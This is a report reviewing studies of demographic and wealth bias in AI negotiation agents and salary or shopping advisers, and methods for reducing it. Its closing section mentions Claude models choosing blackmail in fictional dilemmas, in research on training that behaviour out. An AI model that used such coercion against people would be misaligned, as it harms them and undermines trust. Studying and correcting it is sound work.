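Labelling every buyer with a probability above 50% as B would mislabel some buyers and so tend to hide part of the gap. Using the probabilities is better, although the answer depends on an assumption. Suppose the firm sells equally often in two districts. In the north, 80% of buyers belong to B and the average price is $141. In the south, 20% belong to B and the average price is $135.

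If members of both groups pay the same within each district, B's average is 0.8 × $141 + 0.2 × $135 = $139.80 and A's is $136.20, a gap of $3.60. If only the group affects the price, a rise of 60 percentage points in B's share adds $6 to the average price, so the gap between the groups is $10. The logs fit both explanations equally well. If belonging to B and living in the north each raise the price or leave it unchanged, the true gap lies between $3.60 and $10. The tester should report that range, and can narrow it by surveying some buyers in each district.

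Inferred ethnicity is sensitive information, and European data-protection law allows firms to process it only on limited grounds. Firms should store the labels where neither the agent nor the people who train it can use them.

A live experiment can help find the cause of a price gap in the logs. The firm hides customers' names from the agent in a random half of its conversations and estimates the gap in each half. If women pay $7 more than men when the agent sees names and $4 more when it doesn't, the names account for about $3. The remaining $4 comes from something else, such as how customers write, what they offer or which bicycles they choose.

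## What tests of language models have found

Most published tests of bias in this field ask a chatbot for advice rather than having it bargain. The researcher asks what to offer for a car or what salary to request, changes a name or a pronoun, and compares the answers. These tests are easy to run, but they cannot show how a gap grows or shrinks once the other side replies.

### Agents bargaining with each other

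Khaki and Choi (*Mathematics*, 2026) tested live bargaining by having copies of GPT-4 Turbo play buyer and seller. They gave each player a gender and one of four racial identities (White, Black, Asian or Latino). In some games one player knew the other's gender and race, and in others neither did. Players who had this information made more profit than players in the games without it.

*Evaluating Fairness in LLM Negotiator Agents via Economic Games Using Multi-Agent Systems*, the consulting firm OwnYourAI's summary of the article, reports that sellers who knew nothing about the buyer's group made an average profit of $5.85. Sellers who did know started with higher prices for women and for Latino buyers, and made $1.03 more from Latino buyers than from White ones.

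The $1.03 gap is about 18% of the average profit, but the summary doesn't include the number of games or the spread of the profits, so it is unclear whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. A test would need about 370 games per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size if profits had a standard deviation of $5, or about 133 if the standard deviation were $3. Eight combinations of race and gender also make 28 pairs, so a few wide gaps could appear by chance.

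The extra profit from knowing the other player's identity is hard to interpret too. According to OwnYourAI, buyers who knew nothing about the seller made counteroffers that closely tracked the final price (a correlation of 0.89). Buyers who knew the seller's gender and race tended to offer a fixed $50, and the correlation fell to 0.14. That looks like a general change in how the buyers played, not a judgement about any one group. Perhaps any other fact in the prompt would have had the same effect. A control game in which players learned something irrelevant, such as the other player's favourite colour, would help settle this.

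Khaki and Choi also tried to help disadvantaged buyers by telling their agents to pretend to be desperate, and to plead and beg. According to OwnYourAI, these buyers made counteroffers 13% lower, bargained for 23% longer and gained $6.13 to $6.65 more. The improvement is about six times the gap between Latino and White buyers.

However, pleading may work for anyone. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that behavioural cues raised agents' payoffs by up to 20%. If White buyers' agents also begged, they would probably pay less too, and the gap between groups could return. The experiment shows that a seller running on GPT-4 Turbo makes concessions when a buyer's agent begs, but not that it has stopped treating groups unequally. The method also requires the disadvantaged buyer's agent to lie, and it does not change the seller's agent.

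Models also don't bargain equally well as buyers and as sellers, which is another reason to compare groups within each role. Zhang and colleagues found that 12 of 13 models captured more surplus as sellers than as buyers, though the typical difference was small. Some of the toughest bargainers lost deals as a result. When a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.7 reached one 99.8% of the time as a buyer and 96.5% as a seller. If most of the women in a test were buyers and most of the men were sellers, the difference between roles could look like a difference between the sexes.

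### Advice on what to offer someone else

Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions about named people in 14 situations. In one, the user wanted to buy a used bicycle from the person and asked how much to offer. Others included buying a house, making a job candidate a first salary offer and predicting the result of an election. The researchers wrote three prompts for each situation, with different amounts of detail. They ran each of the 42 prompts 100 times with each of 40 names and collected 168,000 answers.

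Names associated with white men generally got the best results, and names associated with Black women the worst. The pattern was similar in five other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently*, the suggested offer for a bicycle was $150 or $75, depending on the seller's name.

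A buyer who follows such advice may save money, so the harm falls on the seller, and it can be substantial even if the seller bargains. A seller who advertises at $180 and always settles halfway between that price and the first offer would get $165 after an offer of $150, but $127.50 after an offer of $75.

More detail about the item or person had mixed effects, but giving the model a number to start from, such as an estimated value for the bicycle, removed the gaps in most situations. Naming a price had a similar effect in the calls to repair shops.

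Every Black name in the experiment ended in Washington and every white name in Becker, so a reaction to either surname would look like a reaction to race. The comparison between men and women does not have this problem. Salinas and colleagues also chose the purchase questions to bring out stereotypes about social and economic status, so GPT-4's offers may have depended on how wealthy the name suggested the seller was. The seller receives the lower offer either way, but a developer who wants to remove the cause needs to know whether it is race or presumed wealth.

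### Advice on what salary to ask for

Biased advice from a chatbot harms the job candidates who ask it for help. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, asked four versions of ChatGPT to suggest an opening salary offer for a recent graduate joining Google. They varied the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject. Half of the prompts were written as if from the graduate and half as if from the hiring manager. Each version received 98,800 prompts, and the experiment cost $107.60.

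When the graduate asked, all four versions recommended higher salaries for "he/him" than for "she/her". The average gaps ranged from $783 to $1,324, roughly 1% of the salary. When the manager asked, none of the gaps between "he" and "she" passed the strict test that Geiger and colleagues set. Two would have passed the usual 5% test, even after a correction for the 48 comparisons, and both favoured women, by $339 and $551.

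Graduates in the experiment who didn't mention pronouns received the lowest recommendations. The four versions advised them to ask for $1,452 to $3,203 less than a graduate who wrote "he/him". A woman who left out her pronouns to avoid bias would therefore have gained nothing, and the two oldest versions would have given her clearly worse advice.

Gender affected the recommendations much less than whether the graduate or the manager was asking. On average, each version recommended between $4,321 and $22,907 more to the graduate than to the manager. With about 12,350 answers for each combination of version, speaker and pronoun, the test could detect differences far too small for most candidates to notice. A "highly significant" difference is therefore not necessarily large, though even a 1% gap is worth correcting in a service with millions of users.

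Born and colleagues found larger gaps in newer models. Their first experiment used 6,000 open-ended questions based on how professionals had used an AI negotiation coach. The candidates were 35 or 45 and worked as marketing managers, computer systems managers or management consultants. Describing the candidate as a man instead of a woman raised the recommended salary by $2,408 on average, and men got higher recommendations at both ages in all three occupations.

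In the second experiment, only names and pronouns indicated gender. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and sent 80,000 queries to four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. All four recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama, $15,915 for Claude and $5,820 on average. The gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations.

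Even the smallest gap, $1,594 in starting salary, would cost a woman about $18,300 over ten years if employers agreed to the recommended salaries and then gave everyone raises of 3% a year. Employers rarely agree to everything a candidate asks for, so the true cost would probably be lower.

The models also suggested wider salary ranges for men. Claude's range was $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 for women. Born and colleagues take this as a sign that the models encouraged men to negotiate more flexibly. However, part of the difference may result from men's higher targets, because a range set as a percentage of the target widens as the target rises.

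The advice on terms other than salary differed between women and men. In the first experiment, 80% of the recommendations to negotiate childcare support went to women, as did 69% of those for parental leave. Men received 61% of the recommendations for share options and 89% of those for "client engagement", meaning work with clients. In the second experiment, each model ranked the same 25 terms for every candidate. Ten ranked higher for women, 14 ranked higher for men, and one, wellness programmes, showed no significant difference.

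Remote work and parental leave had the largest gaps in women's favour. The odds that a model would rank either one higher were more than twice as great for women as for men. Share options and help with relocation had the largest gaps in men's favour. Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models tended to favour it for men (a correlation of −0.71).

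The candidates had said nothing about children or their preferences, and the models' replies could have included a question about either. Women may, on average, care more about flexible hours, so advice that reflects this could be useful, but Born and colleagues call advice based on such averages statistical discrimination even if the averages are right. They also cite evidence that the difference in preferences shrinks when people can see how much pay family-friendly terms will cost them over the long run. Average preferences are an even weaker defence of the salary target, because a candidate who wants flexible hours may want just as much money.

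Bias in what a chatbot advises people to ask for is harder to notice than bias in the salary it suggests. A woman advised to ask for parental leave gets advice that sounds sensible, and she never sees that a man with the same qualifications was told to ask for shares. If she doesn't ask for shares, the employer may not offer them.

The study doesn't show what people do with the advice. Some will ignore it, and others will have their own salary target. The second experiment used only names that Americans associate with white people, so it didn't test whether the gap between men and women differs for other groups. All the jobs were professional ones in the United States.

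### Agents that choose for a user

An assistant that can read someone's email can work out how much that person can spend. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested whether this affects what the assistant recommends. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The users made identical requests, such as a flight to Chicago for a meeting, and the assistant recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. Since the prices never changed, the assistant could affect what a user paid only by recommending different options.

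The researchers ran about 325,000 trials on 13 models, covering flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes in computer science. Eight models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every area where they gave enough usable answers. The table gives the difference between the average prices recommended to wealthy and poor users for some of the models.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month |
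|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

Most of the price gap between wealthy and poor users came from higher recommended prices for the wealthy. Access to personal data raised the average recommended flight price by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor users, relative to the prices recommended by an agent that knew nothing about the user. For insurance, the corresponding changes were $172 and $14.

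These results don't prove that the agents served wealthy users badly, because a wealthy person may prefer a direct business-class flight, and the more expensive insurance plans tended to cover more. Priyanshu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with users who asked for the cheapest option. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights that averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor users. The gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were only about $20.

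These figures are averages over five recommendations, so they would exceed the cheapest fare of $91 even if an agent had followed the request. But the five cheapest flights are the same for everyone, so the $208 difference means that something other than the request affected Gemini's choices. Its responses rarely mentioned the trade-off. As in the bicycle test, a numerical limit constrained the models better than an instruction in words. A spending limit in dollars brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

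When the researchers blocked access to the user's financial information, gaps in flight prices fell from as much as $198 to $20 or less. Blocking employment information left most gaps in place and widened some. The monthly insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 for GPT-5.5, and from $284 to $317 for Claude Opus 4.8. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the models then relied more on the financial information that remained.

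In another version of the test, the agents had no profile and could learn about the user only from emails. When they saw only subject lines, no model showed a significant gap. When Claude Opus 4.8 could open two emails, its gap on flights was $248, but with the whole inbox it fell to $59. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same pattern. It nearly always opened the two emails about money first, so a two-email limit left it with little except evidence of wealth. A developer who restricts how much an agent may read, without restricting what it reads, could therefore widen the gap.

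The experiment did not test for bias by race or sex, because every user was called Alex. Wealth is not usually a protected characteristic, but it differs between groups, so the same behaviour could affect them unequally. Which groups were worse off would depend on the product. Wealthier users paid more for flights and insurance, but for doctoral programmes the agents tended to send them to higher-ranked departments and poorer users to fully funded places. A poor applicant might welcome the funding, or might lose out by not attending the better department.

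The experiment had a single turn and no opponent, so it did not test whether an agent that assumes its principal can afford more also concedes sooner when it haggles. Real users also have incomes between the two extremes, which would give an agent a weaker signal than in the experiment. The researchers excluded five of the 39 combinations of model and product because the models too often invented options not on the list.

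### Tests that found no difference

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, used a language model as a confidential go-between. Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web address by text chat. After some pairs reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it. Men accepted in 66 of 71 cases (93.0%) and women in 67 of 73 (91.8%).

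This difference is small, but the sample is not large enough to show that men and women accept proposals at equal rates. The data are roughly compatible with men's acceptance rate being anywhere from 7 percentage points lower than women's to 10 points higher. Acceptance is also an indirect measure of bias, since women might accept poor proposals as readily as men accept good ones.

A better measure would be what the model proposed to each side. The model kept the agreed price in 73 of 75 deals, but it added other terms to every deal, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. These terms can favour one side without anyone noticing, and the comparison between men and women did not cover them.

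Tests of hiring show that a null result can depend on the method. Geiger and colleagues cite two studies in which the same version of GPT-3.5 screened résumés. One found extensive gender and racial bias, and the other found neither. Salinas and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no answers may be too coarse to reveal a disparity. For example, if a model advised every user to buy a bicycle, a yes-or-no test would show no disparity, even if the model suggested offering a seller named Emily less than one named Daniel.

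### Who loses, and with which models?

In some of these tests the biased model worked for the person it disadvantaged, and in others it worked for the other side.

| Test | Who got worse terms or advice | Whose agent or adviser caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Khaki and Choi | Latino and female buyers | The seller's |
| Salinas and colleagues | People with names associated with women or Black people | The other side's |
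| Geiger and colleagues | Women asking what salary to request | Their own |
| Born and colleagues | Women asking what salary to request | Their own |
| Priyanshu and colleagues | Wealthy users who wanted the cheapest option | Their own |

Both kinds of bias could affect the same negotiation. If a woman's chatbot tells her to ask for less and the employer's chatbot recommends making her a lower first offer, both errors push her salary down. Someone who tested only the employer's chatbot would miss the bias in hers.

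Women fared worse than men in all of these tests that compared them, except with the prompts Geiger and colleagues wrote for managers. Outside negotiation, the direction of bias is less consistent. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which 11 models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher than white men with identical job applications. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues gave models real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants, especially on riskier loans.

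A possible explanation is that developers have trained their models to avoid bias when rating job applicants, which is a familiar test, but not when suggesting a price or an interest rate. The studies don't test this explanation. A model that favours women in a hiring test may still suggest that they ask for less, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

People who write their own messages could also be at a disadvantage. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had models choose between similar items, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than people did. The test did not involve bargaining, but a buyer's agent with this preference might pass over a seller who wrote an advertisement without a model's help.

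Newer models do not reliably show smaller gaps between men and women. Born and colleagues found larger gaps in 2026 than Geiger and colleagues had found in models from 2023 and 2024, but the two teams used different jobs and questions, so the comparison does not show that the problem has grown. In the newer study, Llama 3.3 70B, the oldest of the four models, had the smallest gap.

The results for wealth are also mixed. Gaps in flight prices grew with size among the GPT-5 models, from $13 for the smallest to $107 for the largest, but were smaller for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5. Some small models had narrow gaps for reasons that would not reassure a developer. For example, Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials, and GPT-5-nano found the financial information but hardly used it.

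The tests of advice and shopping used English prompts and mostly American settings, and they indicated group membership through names, pronouns or personal details, not dialect. Opening offers can change with the language of the prompt, so the results may not hold for a negotiation in Spanish or Korean. It is also unclear whether the models are more biased than people. *LLM Rationalis?* notes that studies of bargaining models rarely compare them with humans in the same scenario.

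These results provide little evidence about the effect of training on negotiation transcripts, because all the tested models were general-purpose. Khaki and Choi point to hidden biases in the training data, but they tested only one model and did not vary its data. Born and colleagues say that the gaps they found could have come from the original training text, later training on human feedback, the instructions or the way the model chooses its words.

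Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned their negotiating models on transcripts and examined whether longer negotiations led to more lopsided outcomes, but they did not compare groups.

The CaSiNo corpus might contain little difference between men's and women's results for an agent to copy. Townsend, Kray and Delecourt (2026), in *People prefer to negotiate with women*, found that women and men in that corpus scored almost the same number of points, and so did their partners. They also asked 180 students to read some of the dialogues and guess the speakers' gender. When the students made a guess, they were right 52% of the time, which is about chance. An agent trained on a shop's own chat logs, with the customers' names attached, would have much clearer cues to learn from.

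## Reducing the disparity and watching for its return

A developer who finds that an agent gives some counterparts worse terms can change the transcripts, the training or the rules for the agent's offers at deployment. Changing the transcripts leaves the agent the most freedom to bargain, while setting rules at deployment gives the developer the most control over the agent's prices.

### Changing the transcripts

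Collecting negotiations from more kinds of people can help an agent that has learned only one population's way of bargaining. An agent that has seen buyers state their true limit at the start can learn to stop pushing them for more. But new transcripts don't help if the sellers in them discriminate. If sellers everywhere take $8 less off the price of the bicycle for group B, more conversations with B only teach the model the $8 gap more accurately.

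Reweighting keeps the same conversations but makes some count more than others in training. Suppose, as before, that sellers refused 60% of low offers from group B and 40% from group A, and that the groups are equal in size. Half of all replies are then refusals. The developer gives each reply the weight

w = (share of that reply overall) / (share of that reply within the buyer's group)

A refusal to someone in B gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, and a counteroffer gets 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. For A, the weights are reversed. In the weighted corpus, sellers refuse each group half the time. A greeting that signals the group also stops predicting refusals, unless sellers reacted to the greeting itself.

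Reweighting requires the developer to know each buyer's group. The developer should also calculate the weights separately within each set of similar offers, or the weights will cancel differences that the buyers' own offers caused. Rare combinations get large weights, so a few unusual conversations can shape the agent's behaviour.

Removing dialogues works well for insults because a reader can spot them in a single conversation. Liu and colleagues point out that deleting the biased replies is enough for a program that picks its replies from a stored collection. Price markups are harder to remove because they show up only when conversations are compared. Dropping every seller who seems to charge women more is unreliable because a fair seller can seem to do so by chance. If prices have a standard deviation of $20, a fair seller who has dealt with 20 women and 20 men has about a 10% chance of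 having charged the women at least $8 more on average.

The developer can also add copies of the dialogues with the cues swapped. Liu and colleagues' version of this method has four steps:

1. List pairs of cues, such as "he" and "she". For the bicycle, the list would include Daniel and Emily.
2. Find every message and reply that contain a cue on the list.
3. Copy them, replacing each cue with its partner and changing nothing else.
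4. Train the model on the originals and the copies together.

When a developer adds copies of the transcripts with the names swapped, each copy has to keep the seller's original offer. Suppose a seller took $20 off for Daniel and $12 off for Emily after the same message. The copies add an Emily who gets $20 off and a Daniel who gets $12 off, so both names average $16 off. If the developer instead asks a language model to write a new reply to each swapped message, the model may offer Emily $12 off again, which would preserve the gap. The original transcripts also have to stay in the training data, because the swapped copies alone would reverse the gap.

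Even a correct swap leaves proxies such as the greeting in place.

Smith and Williams found a similar limit when they retrained BlenderBot on its own conversations with the names scrambled. Retraining reduced a classifier's accuracy at guessing the gender of the first speaker's name from 1.40 percentage points above chance to 0.15. But when speakers introduced themselves with a description such as "I am an elderly woman", accuracy fell only from 2.92 points above chance to 2.32. Retraining on the same conversations without scrambling the names lowered it to 2.47, so scrambling contributed very little.

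A different method, which penalised the model for words it overused with one gender, did better on these descriptions (1.26), but people comparing the two versions found the retrained model slightly less human. Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty, which pulled together the model's internal representations of paired words such as "he" and "she". It eliminated the gap in offensive replies, but they warn that it can make replies less varied.

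### Penalising a gap in the reward

Balanced transcripts don't prevent reinforcement learning from creating a new gap. Bargaining agents usually earn a reward for the share of the available price range they capture, as in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026). The developer can subtract a penalty for unequal results:

J = average profit − λ × |G₁ − G₂|

G₁ and G₂ are the average gains of buyers in the two groups, counting zero for anyone who leaves without a deal, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The developer calculates J over a batch of practice negotiations, since a single negotiation has no gap between groups. This calculation requires group labels for the simulated buyers, but the agent doesn't need access to the labels.

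In the earlier example, the bicycle seller's agent could settle at $130 or hold out for $145. Of the buyers who gave a certain cue, 75% accepted the higher price, compared with 60% of other buyers. Suppose half of the buyers give the cue and the bicycle is worth $160 to every buyer. The table shows the average results per buyer in dollars.

| What the agent does | Profit | Gain, buyers with the cue | Gain, other buyers | J if λ = 0.05 | J if λ = 0.12 | J if λ = 0.25 |
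|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds out only when it sees the cue | 31.88 | 11.25 | 30.00 | 30.94 | 29.63 | 27.19 |
| Holds out with everyone | 30.38 | 11.25 | 9.00 | 30.26 | 30.11 | 29.81 |
| Settles with everyone | 30.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 |

With a light penalty, the agent still earns most by treating buyers differently. With a heavy one, it settles with everyone, which costs the seller $1.88 per buyer. With the middle value, it holds out with everyone, which nearly closes the gap, but only by making the other buyers worse off. A developer who tracks only the gap would consider this a success, so it is important to also report each group's gain.

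*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a penalty of this kind in a game where agents grow and collect berries. Half the agents could move only every second turn, and the penalty applied to the gap between the two groups' past and predicted rewards. It cut the disparity by up to 50–60%, but in the four fairest versions, both groups lost between 44% and 56% of their rewards. A heavier penalty did not always make the result fairer, so developers have to try several settings. The game involved no bargaining, and the size of the loss may be very different for a seller.

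Another approach is to guarantee every group a minimum average result. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) describes a method that reached such a minimum for all groups within a few rounds of training in a small test environment, though total reward fell as the minimum rose. The level of the minimum also matters, because a guaranteed gain of $10 per bicycle buyer would still allow the agent to hold out only when it sees the cue, while $15 would require it to settle with everyone.

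Developers should check what a "fairness" term in someone else's code rewards. *Bridging Semantics and Strategy* (2026) uses a model to forecast how negotiations will end, and its fairness term rewards the model for reproducing the inequality between the two parties in each recorded negotiation. That may make sense for a forecast, but the same term would encourage a negotiating agent to copy the inequality.

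### Aiming for an even split

Some negotiation systems aim for fairness between buyer and seller, which could also leave less room for differences between groups of buyers. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (Shea and Yu, 2024) describes a used-car seller that tries to maximize the smaller of the two sides' gains. If they bargain only over price, the smaller gain is largest at the midpoint between their reservation prices, which is $130 for the bicycle.

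At each turn, GPT-3.5 generates five possible offers. A second model, trained by having the system bargain with itself, estimates where each offer would lead, and the program searches ahead for the best one. GPT-3.5 then puts that offer into words. During training, the reward is the smaller of the two sides' gains, made negative if the seller gets less than half of the total. Ignoring a small adjustment for failure to agree, a price of $130 for the bicycle gives a reward of 30, $140 gives 20 and $120 gives −20. The reward is therefore highest for an even split, and it is higher for a split that favours the seller than for one that favours the buyer.

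Shea and Yu ran 100 negotiations against a GPT-4 buyer. The reservation prices were $12,500 for the seller and $13,500 for the buyer, which left a surplus of $1,000 to divide. They scored each deal by the difference between the two sides' gains, where 0 is an even split and −1 means one side took everything. Their seller averaged −0.12. A seller trained to imitate CraigslistBargain averaged −0.59, and one trained on the same corpus with reinforcement learning averaged −0.68. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because that corpus gives no reservation prices and the two older sellers had to use inferred ones.

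With 30 human buyers, the new seller averaged −0.30 and a prompted GPT-4 seller averaged −0.61. Buyers paid the fairer seller more, an average of $13,032 compared with $12,702, because GPT-4 had been giving them most of the surplus. These figures exclude conversations in which the program misread or misstated a price or a buyer turned down a profitable deal.

Shea and Yu did not compare demographic groups, and their results give only limited reason to expect smaller gaps between them. With GPT-4 as the buyer, the new seller's prices varied much less than those of the other sellers. With human buyers, its prices varied slightly more than the GPT-4 seller's (a standard deviation of $238 against $203). The new seller also doesn't know the buyer's limit, so after its first moves it estimates the surplus from the latest offers. A group that opens with higher offers could still pay more.

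### Pricing under a fairness constraint

Pricing algorithms can limit the price gap between groups directly. Liu and Sun require that two buyers who are alike except for their group never get prices more than δ apart. If a seller would earn the most by charging the two groups $130 and $145 for the bicycle, a δ of $5 forces those prices closer together, perhaps to $135 and $140.

Their algorithm first charges both groups the same prices to learn how each responds, then sets the most profitable prices that the cap allows. It assumes that buyers can pretend to belong to the other group at some cost, so they gain nothing by pretending if the cap is below that cost. In a test on mortgage data, the algorithm lost 30.71% less revenue than a comparison method. The loss is the shortfall from what a seller would earn if they knew everyone's demand and true group.

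This result concerns revenue, but the method has a legal problem. Unless δ is zero, the seller may deliberately charge people different prices because of their group. For race, that is disparate treatment even if the difference is $5. Such a cap is safer as a limit in testing than as a rule for setting prices.

A developer also has to decide whether to correct the agent's guesses about buyers or the prices it bases on those guesses. *Learning Fair Demand Models* compares the two options for a seller who first estimates each group's demand and then chooses prices. In its model, the seller can make the estimates equally accurate for both groups in two ways, which have opposite effects on customers. Choosing between them at random lowers customers' total gain on average, at least at first. So a bargaining agent that guessed buyers' limits equally well in every dialect would not necessarily offer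 them equal prices.

Whether it is better to correct the seller's estimates or its prices depends on the fairness standard. If the two groups are about equal in market size and have paid similar prices in the past, a small step towards equal prices helps customers more when the seller applies it to the estimates. A small step towards equal access helps them more when the seller applies it to the prices. In a case study of vaccine pricing, with customers grouped by income, correcting prices to equalise access was better for both the seller and customers than correcting the estimates.

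### Hiding cues from the agent

A program can remove the buyer's name, photograph and address before a message reaches the agent. This is easy and doesn't require retraining, but proxies such as dialect remain. A stricter version reduces each message to its content, such as "offers $120, can collect today", which also removes the dialect. The program that writes these summaries may misread some dialects, and the agent loses details that could have led to a better deal, such as an interest in the spare lock.

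In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) let a model deciding about a person remove race and gender from the description, send the redacted version to a fresh copy of itself, and read the answer. The copy can't be influenced by facts it never receives. But when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used this option only 24% of the time, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B used it 30% of the time. A third of GPT-4.1's redacted versions still contained a gendered pronoun, as did 78% of Qwen's. It is therefore better to have separate software redact every message, and to test that software too.

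Developers who can access a model's internal activity can suppress the cue there. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, recorded the average internal activity of models reading about people from two groups, such as men and women. The difference between these averages gives a direction representing group membership. As the model ran, they shifted its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two averages, so that the activity indicated neither group.

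In tests on hiring decisions, the method reduced gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every case and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by less than 0.5% for two models and by up to 3.7% for others. No one appears to have tried the method on prices, and a firm that rents a model through an ordinary commercial service cannot use it.

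### Restricting the price

The developer has firmer control if one part of the system sets the price and another writes the message. The pricing part receives only the item, the seller's minimum and the offers so far, so a name or a dialect cannot affect the price directly. The CraigslistBargain design by He and colleagues and the design by Shea and Yu both allow this separation.

The system can still treat groups differently in two ways. It has to extract the buyer's offer from the chat, and if it misreads one group's messages more often, that group will get worse replies. The component that writes the replies also still sees the conversation, and it may be colder to some buyers or pressure them. The developer should therefore check that each message contains the chosen price, and separately compare tone between groups.

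A fixed concession schedule goes further by ignoring the size of the buyer's offers. The agent might ask for $165, then $150, and finally $140. A seller who splits the difference would charge buyers who open at $110 more than those who open at $90, but a fixed schedule treats them the same. The price still depends on persistence, so a group whose members more often accept $150 instead of holding out for $140 will pay more. Telling everyone at the start that $140 is the final price removes this problem, but it also removes most of the reason to negotiate.

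Limits on discounts restrict how much prices can differ between groups. If every bicycle has to sell for between $135 and $145, the average prices of two groups can't differ by more than $10, whatever the agent has learned. The seller loses buyers who would have paid $120, and one group may still be less likely to get a deal at all. Staff who can approve exceptions may also bring the price gap back, so their exceptions need the same checks.

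With a posted price and no bargaining, everyone who buys pays the same. This is the most reliable remedy for unequal treatment in price and the easiest to audit. Its main drawback is that some people can't afford the posted price. In the earlier example of two groups with different limits, the most profitable single price shut one group out. That risk may be acceptable for a cheap item with many sellers, but a seller who posts a price for housing or credit should check who stops buying. The agent can still answer questions and arrange delivery, so its tone still needs testing.

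### Instructing the model, or advising the buyer

Adding "do not discriminate" to the agent's instructions takes almost no effort. In Christian and Mazor's tests, such instructions reduced the average differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people. Individual answers also moved further from the models' blind answers, which they gave when they really didn't know the person's race or gender. In log-odds, a measure of how strongly a model leans towards "yes" or "no", GPT-4.1's answers were 3.85 away from its blind answers without an instruction, 4.85 away when it was told not to discriminate, and 9.24 away when it was told to imagine that it didn't know the person's race or gender.

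Anti-bias instructions can also work in a simple test and then fail in use. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions with models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and the models showed little bias in a plain test of résumé screening. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's culture and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points under some conditions, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral explanations, so reading it did not reveal the bias. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) also reports that even the best debiasing prompts did not work consistently across models and groups. An instruction may be worth including, but a developer should not rely on it without testing it in the full prompt used in deployment.

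The main attraction of advising disadvantaged buyers to bargain differently is that it requires nothing from the seller. Some advice is useful to anyone, such as naming a price, which removed the gap in repair quotes. Other advice is demeaning, such as Khaki and Choi's instruction to buyers' agents to beg.

In both cases, the person who would otherwise be overcharged has to do extra work to get what others get without it, and anyone who doesn't hear the advice still overpays. A firm that knows information closes the gap can show every buyer what similar bicycles recently sold for. Advising buyers is a reasonable stopgap for a consumer group that has no power over sellers, but it doesn't excuse the firm that runs the agent from closing the gap itself.

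### Does a correction carry over?

A developer who corrects an agent until it passes a test may have fixed only what the test measures. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026) shows how this can happen. Language models had written messages about climate change for men and women, or for different age groups, and a model then rewrote them to make each pair of messages more alike. One measure of success was an index of assertive, certain and commanding language. Shrinking the gap in this index increased the average gap in four qualities, including warmth, as judged by models from two separate families.

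Islam also separates the model that chooses which rewrites to keep from the model that grades the result. If one model does both, its scores will improve even if no one else would notice a difference. The gains that remained under independent grading were small. The best approach, which rewrote both messages in a pair, lowered the average gap by about 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 3. A firm that uses a language model to pick the politest version of each reply should therefore have a different model, or people, judge whether politeness is now equal.

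Research on another kind of misbehaviour supports the same conclusion. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from choosing unethical actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced the rate of unethical actions from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits.

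Training on conversations in which the model advised users facing their own ethical dilemmas worked as well on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and better on the broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than demonstrating it. The study did not cover discrimination or bargaining, so it is only indirect evidence that the same would hold for a seller's agent.

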